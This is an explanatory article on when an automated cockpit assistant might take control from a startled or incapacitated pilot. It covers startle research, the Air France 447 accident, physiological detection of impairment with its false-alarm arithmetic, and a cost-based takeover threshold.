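# Sharing and transferring control between a pilot and an AI assistant in an emergency

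## Who flies the aircraft, and what startle does to a pilot

On most airline flights, the pilots take off by hand, switch on the autopilot soon afterwards, and usually switch it off again to land. A person decides on each of these changes. Researchers study whether an assistant should sometimes make that decision in an emergency, because a sudden event can leave a pilot unable to fly well for a while. An assistant here means an automated system, with or without machine learning, that can advise the pilot or fly the aircraft. A takeover is a shift of control from the pilot to the assistant, and a handback is a shift from the assistant to the pilot.

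### Holding control

The pilot selects a heading, altitude or path, and an ordinary autopilot moves the control surfaces to correct any difference between that selection and the aircraft's measured state. On airliners, a companion system called the autothrust adjusts engine power to hold a speed. Neither system has information about the pilot's condition. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) class the autopilot as static automation, meaning that the pilot turns it on or off and the division of work stays fixed in between. With adaptable automation, the pilot can vary how much the machine does. Adaptive automation changes its own share of the work based on the flight situation and measurements of the pilot, such as heart activity or eye movements.

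An assistant that takes over from a startled pilot would be adaptive in this sense. Vogl and colleagues expect that switching automation on quickly when an extreme event has compromised the pilot would save lives and aircraft. They also regard every handoff as a risk, because the person taking control may not know what the aircraft is doing.

The usual term for that knowledge is situation awareness. The standard account, published by Mica Endsley in 1995, divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving what matters, for instance that the altimeter reads 1,500 feet and the speed is falling. The second is understanding what this means, in this case that the aircraft is too slow for this stage of the approach. The third is projecting what will happen next, which might be a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Each level depends on the one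 before it, so a pilot who never looks at the airspeed has little chance of predicting the stall.

Having control, in the simplest sense, means being the one whose commands move the control surfaces. In a two-pilot cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and they swap roles with a spoken call such as "I have the controls". The captain keeps command, meaning responsibility for the flight, even when a copilot or the autopilot is steering. A pilot who has the autopilot on is no longer steering but must still monitor the flight and take over if necessary. Taking over can be hard when the need arises without warning.

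Large airliners currently rely on a second pilot as a safeguard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined whether airlines could fly with fewer than two pilots at the controls, including with one pilot alone during cruise, while remaining at least as safe as with two. In June 2025, the agency concluded that it could not sufficiently demonstrate this with current cockpit designs, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reported that the unresolved risks included fatigue, drowsiness, the loss of cross-checking between pilots, and incapacitation, in which a pilot becomes partly or totally unable to carry out flying duties.

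This is a reason to keep the second pilot, and also a list of jobs an assistant would have to do well before anyone could remove that pilot. Helping a pilot through startle is one of those jobs. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues note in *FOCUS* that startle can partially or totally incapacitate a pilot, and that a lone pilot would have to get through it without help. Many light aircraft already fly with one pilot, so the problem exists whatever regulators decide about airliners.

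### Startle and surprise

Startle is the fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a bang or a bright flash. Thackray (1988), in *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, described its core as a series of muscle contractions that begins with an eyeblink and runs down the body to the legs. It starts within a tenth of a second and lasts from about 0.3 seconds if mild to 1.5 seconds if intense. The heart speeds up, and many people report something close to fear.

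Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what a person expected and what the person perceives. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) explains that even the absence of something, such as an alert that should have sounded, can surprise a pilot, but an absence cannot startle anyone. Startle can also happen without surprise, since people flinch at a loud noise even when they know it is coming. The two often occur together in a cockpit, and aviation writers often use the words interchangeably.

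Surprise seems to be more common than startle. Diarra and colleagues searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American database of incident reports, and found 4,361 reports with some form of the word "surprise" and 583 with some form of "startle". The ratio is only a rough guide, because the people who wrote the reports use the two words loosely.

Startle and surprise impair a pilot in different ways and may end differently. The brain makes a quick, crude judgement of threat and triggers the startle reaction, and a slower analysis follows about half a second later. The reaction fades very quickly if that analysis finds no danger, but a full stress response can build on the reflex if the danger is real. Surprise ends when the person finds an explanation that fits, and no bodily process limits how long that takes.

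### How long the impairment lasts

Accounts of startle in aviation tend to repeat the same few figures, which come from laboratory experiments, mostly more than fifty years old, in which nobody was flying an aircraft. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual figures: startled people perform tracking tasks badly for the first 2 seconds and return to normal within 10, while their performance on visual matching suffers for up to 31 seconds.

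*Recovery of Motor Performance Following Startle* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1969) is the original source of the 10-second figure and part of the support for the 2-second one. Thirty male students used a small stick to hold a wandering spot at the centre of a screen. They knew they would hear sounds, but nobody had told them any would be loud. Two minutes into a half-hour session, a 115-decibel burst of noise came through their headphones. Their tracking error was 65 percent above its earlier level over the next five seconds, and 16 percent above it over the five seconds after that. From then on, the noise did not measurably worsen their tracking, and at some points they tracked better than before it.

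Thackray and Touchstone then re-examined the first five seconds, because another researcher, Vlasak, had just reported that a klaxon disrupted people's line tracing for only 1 to 2 seconds. They found that 28 percent of the error in that interval fell in the first second, 28 percent in the next, and then 17, 15 and 12 percent. Combined with the 65 percent increase, these shares imply that error ran at roughly 2.3 times its normal rate for two seconds, then at 1.4 times, then at 1.2 times, and was about normal by the fifth second. The smaller rise in seconds six to ten followed, so error probably spiked and then declined unevenly. Part of the spike is mechanical, since a person whose arm is jerking cannot steer well, but the later error outlasts the reflex and must have another cause.

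The 31-second figure has weaker support. It comes from experiments by Muriel Woodhead in the late 1950s, in which people matched moving symbols against stationary ones while bursts of noise at 100 to 110 decibels interrupted them. Their performance recovered after 17 to 31 seconds, so the commonly quoted figure is the top of the range. Woodhead was studying distraction, and had tried to accustom participants to the noise beforehand so that it would startle them less. Thackray and Touchstone therefore doubted that her times would apply to a completely unexpected sound. In a report on its research, the MRC CBU, a Medical Research Council psychology unit in Cambridge, put her result at up to 30 seconds and added that knowing when the noise was coming helped little. The effect occurred only in people without ear protection, so it may not apply to pilots wearing headsets.

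Other measurements of thinking after startle vary widely. Vlasak had people subtract numbers continuously, and the 1969 report gives their impairment as 15 seconds, while Thackray, citing the same experiment two decades later, gives it as 30. *Rate of initial recovery and subsequent radar monitoring performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1983) is more informative. Its participants were watching a simulated air traffic control display when it failed, and either a loud or a quiet burst of noise marked the failure. They then had to switch to another task, pressing keys in response to numbers. Both groups took just under 3 seconds on average to make the first response, and both were back to normal speed after 6 seconds. But response times varied more in the group startled by the loud noise, because some people sat dazed while others recovered almost at once. That group also made more errors during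 the first minute, which a measure of speed alone would have missed. Thackray therefore put the impairment of information processing at anywhere from 17 to 60 seconds, which makes 31 seconds a middling value.

Skill may protect people from the effects of startle. In the 1969 experiment, the worst trackers after the noise almost doubled their error, while the best barely changed. The worst group had also been less accurate before the noise. But the experimenters sorted people by their error after the noise, so the sorting itself produced some of that contrast.

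*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 26 professional pilots each flew alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Every 2.5 seconds the pilots heard a number and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even, while also dealing with whatever happened to the aircraft. After each of eight flights they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5. For each extra point of startle, pilots answered about 49 milliseconds more slowly. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers had allowed for startle and for differences between flights and between pilots. More experienced pilots slowed down less.

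A delay of 49 milliseconds is tiny, and how the delay changed over time is more informative. In one flight, lightning struck the aircraft at 400 to 500 feet, with a flash and a clap of thunder, but its effect on the pilots' answers passed quickly. The strike did no damage, and the pilots had nothing to correct. When an engine failed, a flap stuck or cargo broke loose, they had to fight the controls, and their answers stayed slow for the whole 28 seconds of measurement. After the engine failure, their accuracy was also about 25 percentage points lower than in a normal take-off. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of this was startle and how much was workload. They also think that real emergencies startle pilots more than a simulator can, because pilots in a simulator know they are safe.

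None of these experiments timed how long a pilot needs to work out what has gone wrong, but *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes a European project on manual flying in which crews misjudged the problem. Airline crews in simulators broke off an approach, found that the autopilot would no longer turn to a new heading, and had to fly by hand. Birds then hit the engines. In the Boeing 747 simulator, 67 percent of the crews ran the procedure for engines that have flamed out or stalled, although their training prescribed a different one for surging engines. More than half returned to the same runway despite the bad weather that had made them break off the approach. The researchers had expected the exercise to be easy. Every crew landed, but their errors of understanding lasted far longer than any reflex.

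### Air France 447

The best-documented case of a sudden, unplanned handback is the loss of Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. According to the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer agreed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The flight controls also reverted to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

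The pilot flying said "I have the controls", the reaction he had learned. Within two seconds the aircraft had rolled more than 8 degrees with no one touching the sidesticks. He responded with large, rapid roll inputs, almost from one stop to the other, and also pulled the nose up, eventually to 11 degrees. The BEA attributed these excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by the pilots' lack of practice in hand-flying at high altitude. Up to this point the accident fits the laboratory curves fairly well, with the poorest control in the first seconds.

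The later minutes do not fit this explanation. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The second copilot noticed that they were climbing and told the pilot flying to descend, but the corrections were too small. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs, although only a nose-down input could have recovered the aircraft. It climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell. The recordings stopped 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

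The crew partly achieved the first level of situation awareness, which is perception. Both copilots called out the loss of the speed readings about ten seconds after the disconnection. But they failed to understand the situation. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never grasped that they had a simple loss of airspeed information, and never understood that they were stalling. It remains uncertain why the pilot kept pulling. The investigators suggested several possible reasons, including a fixation on the rolling, a wish to climb that he had voiced before the emergency, and a mind too overloaded to make sense of anything.

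The way the autopilot handed back control was part of the problem. When it disconnected, the pilots got an alarm but no reason, and no message that the measured speeds disagreed. The BEA thought any crew would have been surprised. Later, it also became unclear who was flying. The second copilot announced that he was taking the controls and switched priority to his own sidestick, but the first copilot took priority back almost immediately without saying anything.

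The accident does not prove that an assistant should have been flying. The BEA also blamed gaps in training, misleading guidance on the displays and a stall warning that came and went. More importantly, the autopilot had disconnected because its speed data were unreliable, and an assistant relying on the same probes would have had the same problem. To help, it would have needed a way to fly without airspeed data, for example by holding a safe pitch angle and thrust setting, as the crew's procedure prescribed.

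### A lightning strike at 1,500 feet

An invented case, with illustrative figures, shows what the recovery times mean close to the ground. A single pilot is on final approach, 1,500 feet above the ground and descending at 700 feet a minute. Lightning strikes the aircraft with a bang and a flash, and the autopilot disconnects.

Duchevet and colleagues staged a very similar event in an Airbus A320 simulator, with a lightning strike on final approach and electrical faults that disconnected the automation. Five professional pilots each flew it alone. On scales from 1 to 10, they rated their startle at 7.0 and their surprise at 7.6 on average. One recalled trying to work out "what is working and where I am", which fairly describes rebuilding the first two levels of situation awareness.

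If the descent continues unchanged, the time to the ground is

1,500 feet ÷ 700 feet per minute ≈ 2.14 minutes ≈ 129 seconds.

The aircraft loses about 11.7 feet every second, so the recovery times translate into height as follows.

| Time after the strike | Laboratory finding | Height left | Time to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | End of the worst tracking error | 1,477 feet | 127 seconds |
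| 10 seconds | Tracking back to normal | 1,383 feet | 119 seconds |
| 31 seconds | Top of Woodhead's range for symbol matching | 1,138 feet | 98 seconds |
| 60 seconds | Top of Thackray's range for information processing | 800 feet | 69 seconds |

On these numbers, the pilot appears to have time to spare, provided that the aircraft keeps descending steadily. Clumsy control takes up 8 percent of the descent, and even a full minute of poor thinking leaves more than half of it. But with the autopilot gone, a steady descent depends on the pilot during the seconds when tracking is worst. If a startled push on the controls doubled the descent rate to 1,400 feet a minute from the tenth second onwards, the remaining 1,383 feet would last 59 seconds instead of 119.

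The pilot also cannot use all of the height. The time margin, which is the time left before a safe recovery is no longer possible, runs out before the aircraft reaches the ground. If the pilot needs the last 300 feet to stop the descent and climb away, the margin is 103 seconds instead of the original 129, and a minute of impaired thinking uses more than half of that time. The pilot also has to steer the aircraft by hand, so the engine failure in the experiment by Chen and colleagues is a better guide to the likely impairment than their harmless lightning strike.

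An assistant that kept the aircraft steady for the first 10 to 30 seconds would cover the worst of the startle, if it recognised the pilot's condition in time and the pilot used those seconds to recover. Surprise is harder to plan for, because the table doesn't show when the pilot understands what has happened. The crew of Air France 447 had 263 seconds, about twice as long as this pilot has, and two of them were in the cockpit from the start.

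## Detecting a startled or incapacitated pilot

Before it takes over, the assistant needs to estimate the probability that the pilot cannot currently fly safely, called the impairment probability, p. Software has to infer the pilot's condition from signs that sensors can detect, such as a racing heart, sweating skin or a jerk on the controls, because no sensor measures p directly. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower problem of detecting, from a few seconds of recordings, whether something has just startled a person.

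### The signals

Some signs of startle appear much sooner than others. Bogaerts (2023), in *Physiological Sensor Suite*, puts the blink at 20 to 50 milliseconds after the stimulus, tension in the shoulder muscles at 50 to 400 milliseconds, and the rise in heart rate at 3 to 4 seconds. All three signs appeared in the experiment, in which 22 people sat in a darkened room counting coloured dots on a screen and were interrupted six times by the sound of a gunshot. Average heart rate rose from 76 to 82 beats a minute, but participants' heart rates before the shot already varied by a standard deviation of 11 beats, about twice that rise. A reading of 82 is therefore little evidence of startle unless the software also has that person's normal rate.

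Surprise was harder to detect. Bogaerts tried to cause it by occasionally showing a dot in a colour nobody had mentioned, but the expected dip in heart rate did not appear. A detection program, tuned on 12 participants and tested on the other 10, detected startle accurately but surprise poorly. This is a serious gap, given how long the crew of Air France 447 remained confused.

Measurements are also harder to take in a cockpit than in a dark, quiet room. *D-5 Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), a study for EASA, reviews the available sensors. Chest electrodes give the most accurate heart rate, but talking or shifting in the seat disturbs them. A wristband is more comfortable but less accurate. Skin conductance rises when arousal activates the sweat glands. It is best measured on the palms and fingertips, but a pilot needs those for flying, so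 the wrist is again the likely compromise. Both measurements require a reference recording of several minutes.

Cameras can track a pilot's gaze and pupil size without touching the pilot, though sunglasses and changing light interfere. Pupils widen after a startle, but a lightning flash also changes their size. Gaze may be more useful later, as evidence that the pilot is recovering. The aircraft can also monitor the pilot's control inputs. Large inputs from stop to stop, like those on Air France 447, suggest trouble, and so does a long period without inputs when the pilot should be busy. Neither is proof. Rough air, for example, also calls for large inputs.

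Roelen and colleagues warn that European data protection law, national rules on medical confidentiality and pilots' objections could each prevent the monitoring of vital signs.

In *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025) tested such sensors in flight, although they were looking for mistakes and not startle. Nine commercial pilots did a multitasking exercise on a tablet while another pilot flew the aircraft, first straight and level and then in spirals at twice normal gravity. Software classified one-second stretches by whether they contained an error, a task on which guessing would score 50 percent. Using electrical activity in the brain, it was 87.8 percent accurate in flight, compared with 89.2 percent on the ground. Using eye movements, it was 82.5 percent accurate, but that result came from only four pilots because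 the others needed prescription glasses.

The heart signal scored 51.5 percent, little better than chance. McGuire and Moshfeghi suspect that the physical demands of flight masked it. Heart rate may still help to detect startle, because a bang probably affects it more than a mistake on a tablet does. The brain recordings would be hard to use instead because they required 24 electrodes with wet gel on the scalp.

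### From recording to label

Sharma and colleagues built the most complete published example of a startle detector, using recordings from an earlier experiment. The 34 participants were 21 to 45 years old and had no flight experience. Each sat at a desk with a joystick, keyboard and headphones and did a seven-minute computer exercise that imitates flight deck work: keeping a cursor on target, watching gauges, answering radio calls and managing fuel. Five minutes in, some participants heard a 100-decibel noise, meant to startle them without much surprise. They knew that a loud sound might come, but not when, and had already heard three quieter ones at 80 decibels. For the others, the display suddenly switched to reversed video for the rest of the exercise, a change meant to surprise them without startling them.

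Four sensors recorded the heart's electrical activity, blood flow in the ear, skin conductance and breathing. A five-step method turns these recordings into a label.

1. **Filtering.** Each signal contains unwanted variation at other frequencies. For the heart's electrical signal, one filter removed everything slower than 0.6 cycles a second, such as the drift that breathing causes, and another removed everything faster than 100 cycles a second. A third cut out the 50-cycle hum of the mains supply. For blood flow, the filters kept 0.5 to 5 cycles a second, which covers pulses from 30 to 300 beats a minute.
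2. **Cutting a window.** The researchers took a stretch of 3, 5, 7 or 10 seconds from each recording at the marked event. For a calm baseline, they took a stretch from before it. This gave 17 samples each of startle, surprise and baseline.
3. **Computing features.** Software reduced each window to a few numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the minimum, the maximum and the count of peaks above the mean. Five numbers for each of four signals make 20.
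4. **Classifying.** A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a label to a new one. Sharma and colleagues tried three. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that separates two groups with the widest gap. Naïve Bayes works out how typical each number is of each group and combines the results as if the numbers were independent. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.
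5. **Combining the signals.** In early fusion, one classifier receives all 20 numbers together. In late fusion, a separate classifier judges each signal and the majority label wins.

Late fusion gave the best result in every comparison.

| Comparison | Best classifier | Window | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startle or surprise | SVM and Naïve Bayes (tied) | 10 seconds | 85.7% | 50% |
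| Startle or baseline | SVM | 3 seconds | 88.8% | 50% |
| Surprise or baseline | SVM | 7 seconds | 89.6% | 50% |
| Startle, surprise or baseline | XGBoost | 3 seconds | 74.9% | 33.3% |

Skin conductance alone reached about 87 percent in separating startle from baseline, and adding the other three signals did not improve this significantly. The length of the data window made little difference for startle, but surprise was easier to tell from baseline with 5 or 7 seconds of data than with 3.

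### What 17 samples per class can show

These results are good evidence that software can detect the body's response to a loud noise within seconds, but weak evidence of how often the software would be right. Sharma and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the samples and tested on the rest, so a comparison between two classes with 34 samples in total left about seven for the test. Six right out of seven is 85.7 percent, and one more mistake would lower that to 71.4 percent. For a single test with that result, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 42 percent to nearly 100. Averaging over several splits makes the estimate more stable but doesn't add people to the sample. Even if all 34 samples had been tested once and 29 had been classified correctly, the interval would run from roughly 69 to 95 percent.

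The headline figures are also the highest of 72 scores for each comparison, one for every combination of three classifiers, four window lengths and six choices of input (each signal alone and the two kinds of fusion). The highest of 72 noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck, and would probably be lower with new participants.

Even with a larger sample, the labels would still record what the experimenters did, so a participant who heard the noise and barely reacted would count as startled. A questionnaire is one way to check whether participants were startled. In *Preliminary Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Startle and Surprise Inventories*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2025) used data from the same simulator flights as their 2026 study to show that answers to statements such as "It made me physically flinch" measure startle separately from surprise. A detector trained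 on such answers would at least learn from people's reactions. Sharma and colleagues also left out the combination of startle and surprise, which a lightning strike with an autopilot failure is likely to produce, and they say future work should cover it.

More examples of startle are hard to collect because people get used to being startled. In the gunshot experiment, participants rated their startle at 8.5 out of 10 for the first shot and 5.3 for the last. Their surprise ratings fell from 6.6 to 1.2. One pilot can supply only a few good examples, so a practical detector has to learn mainly from other people's data.

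In *Cross-Subject Startle Detection for Pilots on the Flight Deck Using Physiological Signals*, Basavaraju, Jungbluth and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can detect startle in people it wasn't trained on. Using an open dataset with recordings from 18 people, they compared models trained and tested on the same person with models tested on new people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. This is encouraging because pilots have little time to sit for training recordings, but with only 18 people, a real difference could easily go undetected.

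Basavaraju and colleagues found that early fusion worked significantly better than late fusion, the opposite of the later result. The size of the training set may partly explain the difference. A classifier that learns from 20 numbers at once, with only about 27 examples, can easily pick up accidental patterns, and a majority vote among simpler classifiers is less prone to this. Neither result alone is enough to justify choosing a method for a cockpit.

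### False alarms

In the laboratory, the researchers knew when the noise had sounded and cut their windows there. In flight, a detector would have to judge every window, and almost all of them would be calm. An hour contains 1,200 windows of 3 seconds. Suppose that the detector misreads 11.2 percent of calm windows as startle. Then it would give

1,200 × 0.112 ≈ 134 false alarms an hour,

or more than two a minute.

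The 11.2 percent false-alarm rate is an assumption, calculated by subtracting the 88.8 percent accuracy for startle against baseline from 100 percent. That remainder includes both calm people classified as startled and startled people classified as calm, so the real false-alarm rate could be lower or higher. It would probably be higher in an aircraft, where "calm" includes turbulence, radio calls and difficult approaches.

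The system could reduce false alarms by waiting for several startle readings in a row. If errors in successive windows are independent, the number of false alarms is about 1,200 × 0.112ᵏ for k windows. The table also shows the drawbacks of waiting, assuming that the detector recognises 88.8 percent of windows after a real startle.

| Windows in a row | Earliest alarm after the event | False alarms per hour | Real startles caught at the earliest chance |
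|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | 134 | 89% |
| 2 | 6 seconds | 15 | 79% |
| 3 | 9 seconds | 1.7 | 70% |
| 4 | 12 seconds | 0.2 | 62% |

Assuming the errors are independent is optimistic, because whatever causes one misreading, such as a long radio call, will probably still be happening three seconds later. If each misread window had an even chance of being followed by another, three in a row would occur about 34 times an hour instead of 1.7. The catch rate is also optimistic, because the bodily reaction fades in later windows.

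In the hypothetical case of the pilot struck by lightning at 1,500 feet, a three-window rule would raise the alarm after 9 seconds and about 105 feet of descent. The worst of the clumsy steering is over by then, so this kind of detector would come too late for the startle reflex and could only help with the slower impairment of thinking.

It would be better for the assistant to ignore the startle readings until something happened that could startle a pilot, such as a bang, a lightning flash or the loss of the autopilot, and then to consider only the next 30 seconds, or ten windows. If a single startle reading were enough to raise an alarm, a pilot who stayed perfectly calm would still have a 70 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm in those ten windows. Requiring three startle readings in a row would reduce that chance to about 1 percent if errors are independent. If potentially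 startling events came once in ten flying hours (an illustrative figure), the three-reading rule would then produce one false alarm in roughly 900 hours.

The reason a trigger helps so much is that it changes the odds before the sensors contribute anything. Let π be the probability of startle before the reading, s the share of startled windows that the detector recognises, and f the share of calm windows that it misreads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pilot with a positive reading really is startled is

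sπ ÷ (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose the detector catches 88.8 percent of startles (s = 0.888) and gives a false alarm in 11.2 percent of windows without one (f = 0.112). If one window in 100,000 contains a startle, or about one every 83 hours, a positive reading raises the probability of a startle to only about 1 in 12,600. If lightning has just struck and half of all pilots would be startled by it, the same reading raises the probability to 89 percent. Both starting probabilities are illustrative. The sensors are equally accurate in both cases, and nearly all the difference comes from knowing about the lightning.

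A trigger misses a pilot who is surprised when an expected event doesn't happen. It also makes the 11.2 percent less believable, because an emergency raises the heart rate even of a pilot who is coping well. The deeper difficulty is that startle and impairment are different.

In the simulator experiment by Chen and colleagues, a harmless lightning strike startled pilots most, with an average rating of 3.28 out of 5, but their answers were only 0.12 seconds slower than on the runway, about the same as during a normal take-off. An engine failure was less startling, at 2.76, but slowed their answers by 0.46 seconds. A perfect startle detector would therefore have given its highest readings on a flight where pilots hardly needed help. To estimate p, the assistant would also have to consider what the aircraft is doing and whether the pilot's inputs are correcting it.

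### Drowsy and unconscious pilots

Drowsiness and unconsciousness give the assistant more time because they usually last minutes rather than seconds, but they are still difficult to detect from the body alone. Roelen and colleagues describe the usual trade-off between a sensitive alarm that gives many false warnings and a strict one that comes too late. By their account, a pilot has to be asleep or dead for several minutes before the algorithms can reliably report it. Even a missing heartbeat may only mean that the signal has dropped out. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that no available algorithm reliably detects incapacitation in flight. Ries Simons worked on both publications, so they are not independent opinions.

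The assistant can check for incapacitation by asking the pilot to answer a question or press a button, which an alert pilot can do in a second. Airline crews already use a version of this test on each other. Under the "two communication rule", a pilot should suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one if the aircraft is also well off its expected path.

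Some aircraft automatically check whether the crew is alert. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks when the crew last used certain switches, including those on the autopilot panel and the radio. If the crew does nothing for a set time, it displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE". The pilots don't have to wear anything, and they can answer a false alarm by pressing a switch. Airbus worked on a similar system in the early 2000s.

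Prompting the pilot can sharply reduce false alarms, but total incapacitation is so rare that most of the remaining alarms may still be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector of unconsciousness gave 1.7 false alarms an hour, and that the assistant responded to each by prompting the pilot twice. If an alert pilot missed one prompt in a hundred, independently each time, both would go unanswered about once in 5,900 hours. Roelen and colleagues put medical incapacitation in flight at no more than 0.45 cases per million hours, or one in about 2.2 million hours. The assistant would therefore wrongly conclude that the pilot was unconscious about 375 times for every real case. It would need a detector with fewer false alarms, more prompts, or other evidence such as an aircraft drifting off course.

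Prompts don't detect startle, because startled pilots can still answer them. After the simulated lightning strike, pilots' accuracy on the spoken numbers was only about 5 percentage points lower than on the runway. A missing answer is also ambiguous. Pilots responded less just after each emergency, when they were conscious but had been told to put flying first. Roelen and colleagues describe a related problem that doctors call subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot may be disoriented or obstinate yet "physically able and vocally responsive". Such a pilot may deny that anything is wrong.

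Human colleagues are also slow to notice this condition. In a 1971 simulator study cited by Roelen and colleagues, crews took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise a subtly incapacitated pilot, and 90 seconds on average. In 90 seconds, the pilot on final approach would descend 1,050 feet, leaving the aircraft 450 feet above the ground with 13 seconds of the 103-second time margin remaining. Boeing's monitor would not help, because it suppresses its message below 20,000 feet and whenever the flaps are out.

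## Deciding when the assistant should take over

Whether the assistant should take over depends on the pilot's condition, the harm that could result from taking over unnecessarily or failing to take over when needed, and the time left to correct either mistake. A 10 percent chance that the pilot cannot fly safely may therefore justify a takeover in some emergencies but not in others. The assistant can also base its decision on the aircraft's predicted path and on how the pilot's actions compare with those it would take itself.

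### What sets off a takeover

A path trigger predicts where the aircraft is going and acts if the predicted path is dangerous, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does on some fighter aircraft. A condition trigger acts when the pilot shows signs of startle, drowsiness or unconsciousness. A mismatch trigger acts when the pilot and the assistant disagree, for instance about which way to steer.

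| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Delay after the lightning strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Dangerous flight, whatever the cause | An impaired pilot whose aircraft is still on course | About 19 seconds in the example below |
| Condition | A dazed or unconscious pilot, before the aircraft strays | A calm pilot who has misunderstood the situation | 3 to 12 seconds for startle, minutes for unconsciousness |
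| Mismatch | A calm pilot who is doing the wrong thing | A mistake that the pilot and the assistant share | Depends on when the two first disagree |

Every normal landing involves a descent towards the ground, so on final approach a path trigger has to compare the aircraft's position with its intended path. Suppose the trigger acts when the aircraft is 100 feet too low (an illustrative figure), and the startled pilot doubles the descent rate from the tenth second after the strike. The error then grows by 11.7 feet a second and reaches 100 feet after another 8.6 seconds, when the aircraft is at about 1,183 feet. The trigger would not act if the pilot were dazed but the aircraft happened to stay on its path. It also depends on the aircraft's sensors, some of which had failed on Air France 447.

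Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, calculated how long a path trigger can afford to wait for a human. They simulated a drone meeting another aircraft while its remote pilot's commands arrived up to 10 seconds late. In each situation, their program gave an evasive manoeuvre a score of zero and gave one more second of waiting a score of

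1 − min(1,220 ÷ h, 122 ÷ v),

where h is the predicted horizontal distance at the closest point and v is the vertical separation, both in metres. Waiting scores above zero as long as at least one of these distances exceeds its limit of 1,220 or 122 metres. The program also allowed for the other aircraft turning or changing speed at random. The result was a map of waiting times, which ran from 1 to 40 seconds and were mostly between 5 and 10.

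The automation took over if the map allowed less than 4 seconds or if the drone was about to come too close. Tabassum and Bai tested this rule in 10,000 simulated encounters. It led to 83 percent fewer decisions to give the automation control, on average, than having the automation step in whenever a pilot command was missing, and it caused no near collisions. The pilot was a computer model, and a late radio signal is a simpler problem than a startled person. Still, the study is good evidence that a system can often leave a human in charge for several more seconds at little risk if it calculates how long to wait in each situation.

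Condition triggers can act before the flight path changes, and some developers hope to make them act before the pilot is impaired. AIN's *Honeywell and Harmon Eyes Tackle Pilot Sleepiness in the Flight Deck* (2025) describes HarmonEyes software that uses eye movements to forecast when a person will become overloaded or very tired. Co-founder Adam Gross argues that a warning at the moment of overload comes too late. Forecasting makes sense for a workload that builds up over minutes, but eye movements can't predict sudden events such as a lightning strike.

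Mismatch triggers have a different weakness, because a disagreement between the pilot and the assistant does not show which of them is wrong. A pilot who looks away from the runway may have seen another aircraft that the assistant's camera missed. One answer is for the assistant to respond mildly at first. Roelen and colleagues describe a proposed system that would judge whether the pilot's inputs suit the situation and give advice before giving a warning.

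### The takeover threshold

The assistant can make two mistakes. It can take over from a pilot who was coping, which interrupts the pilot and may leave it unclear who is flying. It can also leave an impaired pilot in control. We write F for the harm from a needless takeover and M for the harm from a missed one. For now, we assume that correct decisions do no harm.

With an impairment probability of p, a takeover is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of holding back is pM. Taking over is the cheaper choice when

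pM > (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed takeover is 20 times as harmful as a needless one, then F = 1, M = 20 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. These values are illustrative, and only their ratio affects the threshold. At this threshold, the assistant should take over even though the pilot is probably fine, and 20 of every 21 such takeovers would be needless.

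With such a low threshold, a startle detector can be useful for calling off a takeover rather than triggering one. Suppose that lightning startles half of all pilots, and that one startled pilot in five cannot fly safely for a while. Then p is 0.10 as soon as lightning strikes, before any detector reading. With the detector accuracy assumed earlier, a startle reading raises p to 0.18 and a calm reading lowers it to 0.022. The lightning alone justifies a takeover, and only a calm reading would change that decision. If every startled pilot were unable to fly, p would be 0.11 even after a calm reading, so the assistant would take over regardless of the reading.

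The derivation also assumes that the assistant always succeeds once it has control. If it fails to rescue an impaired pilot in a fraction q of cases, taking over from such a pilot costs qM instead of nothing, and the threshold becomes

F ÷ (F + (1 − q)M).

If the assistant failed half the time, p would have to exceed 0.091, nearly double the original threshold. Holding a steady descent is routine for an autopilot, but the lightning that disconnected the autopilot may have damaged equipment that the assistant needs. Emergency procedures are harder. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested agents built on language models in a simulated cockpit. The agents left out steps in some runs, and departed from an aircraft's own procedures where these differed from general aviation knowledge.

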